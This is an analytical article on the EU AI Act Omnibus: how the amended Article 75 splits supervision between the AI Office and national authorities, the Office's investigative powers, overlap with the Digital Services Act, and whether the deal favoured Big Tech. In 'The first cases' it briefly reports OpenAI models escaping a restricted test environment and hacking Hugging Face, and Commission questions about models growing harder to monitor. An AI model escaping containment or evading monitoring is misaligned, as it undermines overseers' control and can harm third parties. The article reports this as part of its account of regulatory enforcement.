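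A company that only lists or advertises someone else's nudification app normally doesn't break Article 5, because it neither puts the system on the market nor uses it. The Commission therefore used the Digital Services Act to send requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps.

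## Who enforces the amended law

A small undressing site and Grok can break the same ban but have different supervisors. A national market surveillance authority supervises a site built on someone else's openly released model. The Commission's AI Office supervises Grok because Grok is part of X, a very large platform. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that national authorities oversee the Act's prohibited practices and the AI Office only coordinates them, but this is not true of Grok.

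### How Article 75 divides the work

The amended Article 75, in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems:

- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU

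The 2024 Act already let the Office supervise a system whose provider had also built the model. The Omnibus extended this supervision to cases where another company in the same group built the model, and to the large platforms, and gave the Office sole responsibility for it.

Some systems in the first group stay with national authorities anyway:

- AI related to products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices
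- AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure
- AI provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions
- AI for the administration of justice

None of these exceptions applies to the second group. The third exception is also badly drafted. It covers systems only "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6), which is about financial institutions, so the condition presumably doesn't limit the exception for police and border authorities.

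The AI Office supervises providers, and deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. A retailer that uses a model maker's chatbot therefore stays under its national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI that EU institutions use.

| System | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from the company that made its model | AI Office | One company developed both |
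| Start-up's CV screener built on another company's model | National authority | The companies are unrelated; the AI Office supervises only the model |
| AI picture editor inside a large social network | AI Office | It is part of a very large platform, whoever made the model |
| Bank's own credit-scoring model | National financial supervisor | It normally isn't built on the bank's own general-purpose model, and the exception for financial institutions would apply if it were |

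Small changes in the facts can change which authority supervises a system. If the model maker bought the start-up, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the CV screener. If a hospital used the chatbot to rank job applicants and so became the provider of a high-risk system, its national authority would supervise that system.

If the bank instead bought a credit-scoring tool from a model maker, the AI Office would supervise the model maker and the financial supervisor would supervise the bank, because the exception covers only systems that financial institutions provide. If the tool then rejected too many applicants from one group, the two authorities might first have to find out whether the model or the data the bank fed into it was the cause.

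The split also makes it harder to complain. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that anyone can use the AI Office's online complaint tool, even without a professional connection to the company. But the tool covers only systems under the Office's exclusive responsibility, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know whose model the hiring software runs on, so they can't easily tell which authority to contact.

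### What the AI Office can do

If the AI Office suspects that a model maker's chatbot has poor safeguards against fake nudes, it can look into the matter in response to a complaint or on its own initiative, and can gather information before opening a formal investigation.

The Office can ask the company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It must answer a request made by formal decision. The Office can also order the company to keep its records, explain how the chatbot works and give officials access to it.

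Officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. This power covers only premises in the EU, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory in San Francisco. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive, but can't decide whether it is necessary.

The company can offer commitments, such as a better filter and regular tests. If the Office accepts them, they become binding and the case ends. The Office can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments, the facts change materially, or the company gave wrong or incomplete information.

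Otherwise, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides that the company broke the law. The company has a right to defend itself and to see the file, apart from confidential and internal documents. The Office can then order changes, impose a fine within the Act's usual limits, or take the chatbot off the market. It must notify the national authorities concerned before restricting or withdrawing a system. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments.

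Daily penalties put pressure on a company that still refuses to comply. The daily cap is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which is clumsy and ambiguous wording. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, 5% of average daily turnover (€10 million) would be €500,000 a day. Read literally, the wording would also allow 5% of annual turnover, or €182.5 million a day, which would equal the company's whole annual turnover after 20 days. The law requires these penalties to be proportionate, so the lower figure is almost certainly correct.

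The company can challenge the Office's decisions at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine or daily penalty. The Office normally has five years after a breach ends to impose either penalty.

If a high-risk system under the Office's supervision needs an outside conformity assessment before it goes on sale, the Commission is also responsible for that assessment. It must delegate the work to a notified body, which the provider pays.

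### The four-month deadline

A national authority that suspects one of the Office's companies of breaking the Act must send a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact instead of opening its own case. The request must name the company and set out the facts and the rules in question.

The AI Office then has at most four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, explain why. If the Irish authority had sent a request about the chatbot on 2 December 2026, it could have waited until 2 April 2027 to learn whether there would be a case. There is no deadline for finishing a case. If the Office declines, Article 75 doesn't let the national authority take over, though national regulators may still be able to act under other laws, such as data protection law.

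### Two laws for the same platform

The DSA already requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to pay for independent audits. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, the Commission should look first at these assessments, measures and audits when it assesses AI on such a service. For the social network's picture editor, it would start with the platform's risk assessment. The AI Office can still investigate a breach of the AI Act afterwards.

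The Commission enforces both laws against these companies, but it can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office can ask for the same documents again under its own powers, so refusing consent is more likely to delay a case than prevent it. When setting a fine, authorities should take into account any final penalty the company has already received for the same conduct.

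ChatGPT is an early test of this arrangement because the Commission has designated it a very large search engine, which puts it in both of the AI Office's groups. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface. She sees the DSA as the main law for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act as necessary for duties on the model. She recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared method for rating risks. The limit on reusing information could make that harder.

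### Documents for equality bodies and other watchdogs

Article 77 of the 2024 text let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination bodies, request the documents that companies keep under the Act about Annex III systems. Under the Omnibus, these bodies send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary and pass it on "without undue delay".

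Once the high-risk rules apply, an equality body that suspects a CV screener disadvantages older applicants will be able to ask the authority for the results of the vendor's bias tests, without having to work out which company holds them. The new text covers information as well as documents, isn't limited to Annex III systems, and requires the two authorities to help each other.

Equality bodies now depend on another authority, which may be slow or short of staff, and the law does not say how many days that authority has to reply. Bodies that can demand information directly from companies under other laws keep that power, so the change matters most in countries where equality bodies have weak powers of their own.

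### How ready the authorities were in December 2026

By 25 November most countries had named their authorities, up from eight in March. Only Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from Green members of the European Parliament. Denmark still had no national supervisor in early August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), but it was not among the three countries listed as missing in November.

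The press release announced a letter from 81 members of Parliament from the Green, left-wing, liberal and social democratic groups. They asked the Commission to look for nudification apps from 2 December without waiting for complaints, and to threaten infringement proceedings against countries that still had no enforcement authority. They also asked for permanent funding for enforcement and victim support in the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

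In another press release, the digital spokesman for Austria's opposition Greens, Süleyman Zorba, blamed Austria's delay on a year of arguments over which body should be responsible (Grüne, 2026). Without an authority in place, a woman in Vienna whose picture appears on an undressing site has nobody in Austria to complain to under the AI Act, and the AI Office can't step in if the site uses a model from an unrelated company. The European Commission says people can enforce the bans directly in court, but she would first have to find out who runs the site.

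Once named, an authority still needs staff to investigate. Germany chose its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to a Tagesspiegel report that Köver cites. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August. By late September, the Office's AI safety unit had about 40 people, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises.

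Those numbers describe specialists who work mainly on models, so they don't show how many people will supervise chatbots and platform features. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves its budget and number of posts to the normal budget process. The Office can recover the cost of a case from a company that broke the rules, but fines go to the EU's general budget. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Commission had counted 62 fewer officials across the EU as a saving from central supervision, but that saving depends on the AI Office having enough people to do the work.

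### The first cases

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a restricted test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It was unclear whether the Act covered the incident, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release.

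In November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

These requests concern general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises under separate powers, so they reveal little about how it will use Article 75. By early December, the Commission had apparently announced no fines and no findings that a company had broken the Act. In an open letter, The Future Society and two other organisations urged EU leaders to support stronger steps where necessary, including independent evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties on model makers rely heavily on what the companies themselves declare.

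### Whether one supervisor is better

Parliament and the Council justify central supervision mainly on grounds of consistency, since authorities in several countries could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. The AI Office already supervises the underlying model, so its staff can check whether a failure comes from the model or the product built on it. A small national authority would struggle to hire people who can do that, and three countries had no authority at all.

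A chatbot normally works in much the same way in Tallinn and Lisbon, which weakens the objection that the AI Office is too far from users. Distance matters more when harm depends on the local language or on how a particular employer uses the system. National authorities still supervise most deployers, but they will need the AI Office's help if the provider holds the evidence.

Political pressure is a more serious concern. The 2024 Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes laws and negotiates with foreign governments. The New York Times reported in September that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strongly, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament from von der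 Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The Commission has enforced competition law against large American companies for decades despite similar pressure, so a political institution can be a tough regulator. Court review and published decisions also help, but much less when the AI Office doesn't open a case. Parliament and the Council could have let a national authority take over if the Office declined a well-founded request or missed the four-month deadline. Companies would have been a little less certain who supervised them, but one overstretched office could not have blocked a case by not opening it.

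## Whether the deal was a concession to Big Tech

Many critics see the whole Omnibus as a concession to the largest technology companies, which would also benefit from a slow or timid AI Office. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported on the day of the deal that critics saw Europe "caving in to Big Tech", meaning companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

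### The charge

The most detailed version of this argument is *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying. They compared the Commission's November proposals with papers that companies and trade associations had sent to officials, found close matches, and concluded that a long campaign by Big Tech and the Trump administration to delay the AI Act had "clearly paid off".

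They published this in January, before the negotiations. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* opposes the final deal, arguing that the EU reopened the law before its main safeguards applied, with weak evidence and too little public consultation. EDRi fears that powerful companies will now treat the period before a law applies as "a second chance to weaken rules they dislike". Amnesty International, which joined EDRi and seven other groups in calling for the deal's rejection, said it "emboldens industry lobbying". The Greens and The Left, which spoke of "blackmail" in Parliament, also objected to reopening the Act.

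The charge consists of four claims: large technology firms asked for the changes, they got what they asked for, they gain the most, and the public loses protection in the meantime.

### What the largest firms asked for

Large technology firms asked for changes to the Act. Meta, in its *Call for Evidence* (2025) submission five weeks before the Commission made its proposal, asked the EU to pause the entire Act, delete the rules for general-purpose models and narrow the high-risk class. It argued that the computing threshold for systemic risk measures the wrong thing, since a huge translation model could exceed it while a small model trained for influence operations would not.

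Google's *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025) called for targeted changes instead of an overhaul, including a threshold ten times higher. The *Position Paper on the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported much of the Commission's proposal and added eight requests.

The technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Its ten biggest spenders together spend more than the top ten in pharmaceuticals, finance and car-making. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated the totals from the EU's transparency register, where organisations declare their own lobbying costs. The figures cover lobbying on all EU laws, so they don't show spending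 on the AI Act alone.

The same groups counted 38 meetings in the current term between Meta and members of Parliament from the ECR and the two political groups to its right, compared with one meeting with far-right members in the whole previous term. Some of this increase may reflect better records, because Parliament did not extend the duty to publish such meetings to all its members until late 2023. The three political groups also hold more seats than their predecessors did. They gave Meta little help on the final vote, when the ECR abstained and the Patriots tried to have the agreement rejected. They may have mattered more in March, when Parliament adopted its plan to move all twelve product laws.

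Similarities between the proposed changes and companies' positions are better evidence of influence than meeting counts, but they have limits too. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) points out that seven of the eight changes in the January analysis align closely with Big Tech's positions. However, only three of the eight concern the AI Act: the delay, the end of registration for systems that providers consider exempt, and the wider use of sensitive data to correct bias. The other five are in the separate proposal on data and privacy. The final law contains the delay and a stricter version of the rule on sensitive data, but it keeps registration.

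A match also doesn't show who persuaded the Commission. Smaller companies and several governments wanted simpler rules too, and the EU's data-protection authorities supported wider bias testing within tight limits. The analysis concentrates on requests that the Commission adopted, so it would tend to suggest influence even if most of Big Tech's requests had failed. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the analysis, but none of them did.

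### What they got

A fairer test includes the requests that failed.

| Request | Made by | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | No |
| Delete the rules for general-purpose models | Meta | No |
| Raise the computing threshold tenfold | Google | No |
| Limit copyright duties for models trained outside the EU | Google, Meta | No |
| Fix the high-risk dates at December 2027 and August 2028 | CCIA Europe | Yes |
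| Allow 12 months for marking and labelling, for new and old systems | CCIA Europe | Four months, for marking by older systems only |
| Keep the Commission's plan to end companies' AI literacy duty | CCIA Europe | No, but the duty is softer |
| Allow sensitive data for bias testing in all AI systems | Google, CCIA Europe | Yes, where strictly necessary |
| Give every company the relief meant for smaller firms | CCIA Europe | No |
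| Reduce the number of authorities a company deals with | Meta | Partly, through the AI Office |

The firms got much of what they wanted on timing and bias testing, but little on the rules for their own models. Google had also asked for at least six months between the final code on marking and the start of the duties. The gap was almost that long for older generators, but less than eight weeks for new ones.

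Google has also not received the classification rule it wanted so far, under which a system would count as high-risk only if its provider positively stated that it was for a high-risk use. The Omnibus did not add such a rule, and the Commission's draft guidelines would also consider how broadly the provider advertises the system.

CCIA Europe called the delay "the bare minimum" after the deal. Its AI policy lead, Boniface de Champris, said it was "disappointing to see so much effort and political grandstanding yield so few results". The table supports much of his complaint, though lobbyists have good reason to sound dissatisfied while other digital laws are still under negotiation.

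### Who gains from which change

The delay to the high-risk rules helps anyone who sells or uses high-risk AI, from hiring start-ups to banks, and that includes Big Tech. Google worried that a general advertising tool would count as high-risk if a customer occasionally used it to advertise a job, and Meta had similar worries about software that recognises public figures in photographs. But these uses are small parts of very large businesses. A start-up whose only product is a CV screener has far more at stake and is less able to pay for compliance without standards to follow.

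The transfer of machinery mostly benefits industrial manufacturers. Reuters names Siemens and ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, among the businesses that called for it. DIGITALEUROPE called it a "major win for Europe's manufacturers" and estimated it would save a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. That is more than thirty times the Commission's highest estimate of the cost for one high-risk system, including verification.

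The two lobbies overlap, however. DIGITALEUROPE led a letter from more than 50 associations asking for the machinery change, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say that DIGITALEUROPE's members include all the Big Tech companies. Even so, a company that makes chatbots gains little from lighter rules on machinery such as robot arms.

The clearest benefit for the largest AI companies is the extra time to mark AI-generated content, which they get because their generators were already on the market in August. But the Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine their providers began on schedule. The new ban on nudification apps adds a duty for every provider of an image generator, including Musk's xAI.

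Central supervision means these companies now deal with one authority for many of their products, as Meta wanted. But if the AI Office uses its powers firmly, they may be worse off than under the fragmented system Meta complained about.

BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) also objects that the deal expands "regulatory privileges to larger companies". It does, but only to companies with fewer than 750 employees. CCIA Europe wanted the same relief for everyone, arguing that a system's risk depends on its use, not its provider's size. That is a sensible argument against lighter safety requirements for small firms, but a weaker one against simpler forms and lower fine caps, which leave the safety requirements in place.

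Big Tech has more to gain from the companion proposal on data and privacy. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) reports that the proposal would let companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI use Europeans' personal data to train AI models. The outcome is still uncertain. Markeviciute complained in *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives. All eyes turn to Digital Omnibus* (May 2026) that the Council had significantly watered down the Commission's plans. Duffy warned in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (October 2026) that a huge lobbying campaign, backed by Germany and Ireland, threatened to severely weaken data protection.

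The AI deal was a concession to industry in general, and negotiators fought longest over a concession to European manufacturers. Big Tech also benefited, but it did not get the changes it valued most. Much of the public argument treats the two proposals as one, which makes the case that the AI deal was a concession to Big Tech look stronger than it is.

### Pressure from Washington

The US government had pushed the EU to soften its approach to large technology companies since President Trump took office in January 2025. In August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hit American companies, as Euronews reported. Some people feared that the Commission would give in. It answered in September that the simplification package should "help EU companies".

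AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026) lists US pressure as one of four causes of the deal, alongside complaints from industry, Chancellor Merz's intervention and the August deadline. The timing is consistent with US pressure being a cause but doesn't prove it, because the Commission had announced its simplification programme in February 2025, and Draghi had criticised EU technology rules before Trump was elected.

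The content of the deal suggests that Washington was not the main influence on it. The rules for general-purpose models fall heavily on American companies, so they were the obvious concession for the EU to offer, but the Omnibus left them almost unchanged. The biggest change that negotiators added for business came from Germany. Parliament and the Council also both added a ban after a scandal involving an American company's chatbot.

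US pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act, and could affect how firmly the AI Office enforces it.

### What people lose in the meantime

The claim that people lose protection is the strongest part of the charge. New high-risk systems can go on sale for another 16 months without meeting the Act's requirements, and some may stay exempt permanently. EDRi stresses that organisations already use AI in workplaces, health, education, policing and migration, so the delay affects people now.

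Some of the warnings went too far or no longer fit the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said ending registration would give companies "a blank check", but Parliament and the Council kept registration. EDRi accepts that this decision stopped one of the Commission's worst proposals. BEUC likewise says the negotiations blocked the most harmful changes, and its *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) lists the rules on credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing among the protections that remain.

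The two lobbying watchdogs also warned, citing CDT, that the delay would leave emotion recognition and face recognition in public places on the market for longer. This is true of uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as inferring shoppers' emotions from their faces or searching old CCTV recordings for a suspect's face, but the Act already bans most emotion recognition at work or in schools.

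But a rejected job applicant loses the same protection whether Google, a hiring start-up or a slow standards committee caused the delay. The loss is a good argument against the deal, though it is little evidence of whether Big Tech was behind it.

### The case for the deal

The deal's defenders say it made the Act workable and kept its substance. Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Cypriot presidency, said the agreement "significantly supports our companies by reducing recurring administrative costs" (Vaid Dhulia). According to AI Law Wiki, Commission President von der Leyen praised both an "innovation-friendly environment" and stronger protection for citizens. The European Parliament said the measures help companies "while maintaining the law's main provisions and risk-based approach".

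Parliament's lead negotiators, Kokalari and McNamara, prioritized the product rules and the nudification ban, respectively. Neither seems to have simply carried out Big Tech's wishes.

European business groups took credit. "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry," said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, about the machinery change. EDRi could cite the same statement to support its own case. DIGITALEUROPE also cited a projection that the AI Act would cut AI investment by nearly 20%, but it comes from a July 2021 study, three years before the Act entered into force and before Parliament and the Council had settled its content.

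The main defence of the delay is that companies can't follow rules without standards. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli disputes this because the standards are voluntary. She thinks the member states' failure to set up enforcement was a bigger problem, since the Act legally needs authorities but not standards.

Her point is legally correct, though it understates how hard it would be for a small firm to comply without standards. It also weakens the idea that the delay was purely a favour to business. Many of the governments that approved the delay in the Council had missed their own deadlines under the Act, so they were giving themselves more time too.

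Defenders also say that the deal only postpones protection. That is wrong for systems that keep the exemption for products already on the market, and whether it is true for machinery depends on rules that the Commission hasn't written yet. Reuters notes that the Act is still considered the strictest AI law in the world. This is some evidence against calling the deal a surrender, but the delayed rules don't protect anyone until they apply.

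### The complaint that it did too little

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July, digital-rights groups thought the EU's wider effort to loosen digital rules went too far, while industry thought it was too slow. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a compromise is fair, because each side may be objecting to a different fault.

Raposo thinks a later start date won't fix the Act's problems because they lie in its design. Harmonised standards are meant to work across sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, and she argues that a standard suited to one may be close to meaningless for another. The Omnibus lets a single notified body check a product under several laws, but that helps only if enough bodies have the necessary expertise. She also finds the division of work between national authorities, the AI Office and the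 AI Board still unclear.

Raposo is also sceptical of regulatory sandboxes. A company that joins one invites close scrutiny from regulators and gets little in return beyond protection from fines, with no tax relief or similar reward. It isn't clear who should supervise a test that several laws cover, or how the Act's permission to reuse personal data in a sandbox fits with the GDPR's limits on reuse. She accepts that the new EU-level sandbox does, on paper, address the difficulties small developers face with differing national sandboxes.

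She responds to the charge that the deal was a concession to Big Tech by arguing that complicated rules don't necessarily protect people better, because they favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time". By this argument, a simpler law could hurt Google's position more than a strict one. This is plausible for paperwork, which costs small firms proportionately more, but less convincing for the rules on general-purpose models, because the strictest of those rules apply only to the most capable models.

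Her case has a gap, too. She says the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but most of her examples concern late standards, scarce assessors and overlapping authorities. She doesn't identify a requirement in Articles 9 to 15, such as bias testing or human oversight, that the EU should drop. Her one example about general-purpose models is also weak. She objects that few developers can confidently tell whether a model crosses the computing threshold, but few train models anywhere near it.

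Raposo praises the nudification ban because it fixes a specific problem, and she wishes Parliament and the Council had written the rest of the Omnibus the same way.

Several industry commentators share her disappointment, though they want different things. Markeviciute, whose publication belongs to a lobby group that has campaigned for looser data rules, called the result for products "far more modest" than expected. She doubts that later Commission acts will resolve the overlaps in time. The law firm Linklaters writes in *Omnibus agreement* that the Commission had proposed only modest simplifications and that the negotiators then weakened them. The firm still welcomed the delay and the machinery change.

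*AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), published in February by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, asked Parliament and the Council to split the delay from the other reforms, so that they could pass it quickly and discuss the rest properly. CCIA Europe, another trade association, had suggested the same if talks dragged on. Splitting the proposal would have freed the argument over machinery from the August deadline and given critics more time to examine the permanent changes. The Commission kept the package together, so anyone who wanted the delay had to accept the rest.

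### Where the three views part

All three camps accept that the standards were late, and few people object to the nudification ban. They disagree about the high-risk rules, which EDRi regards as overdue safeguards, the deal's defenders as sound rules with too early a start date, and Raposo as badly designed. Better evidence should be available after December 2027, when some CV screeners will have to comply and older ones won't. If researchers could compare the two groups, they could find out whether the rules reduce unfair rejections and how much they cost. They would have to allow for other differences, since the older tools may be worse for reasons unrelated to the Act.

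Defenders and critics of the deal also disagree about whether the delay was a pause or the start of a retreat. If CEN and CENELEC finish the standards and the rules start on time, the defenders will have been right. If the Commission proposes another delay even though the standards are ready, EDRi's warning that the delay gives lobbyists a second chance will look justified. Raposo's view would gain support if companies still couldn't work out how to comply once the standards were finished.

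Internal documents would do more than the passage of time to settle whether companies influenced the proposal. Drafts of the Commission's proposal and minutes of its meetings could show whether officials changed a provision after a company asked them to, or had already planned the change. Records of trade talks with Washington could show whether officials made changes in response to US pressure. Until someone publishes these documents, the similarity between the firms' requests and the Commission's proposal is suggestive but can't show who influenced whom.

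The largest companies may benefit from central supervision, depending on which cases the AI Office opens, how long they take and how often it turns down requests from national authorities. If it regularly declines well-supported requests about the biggest firms, the Omnibus will have helped Big Tech more than is apparent from its text.
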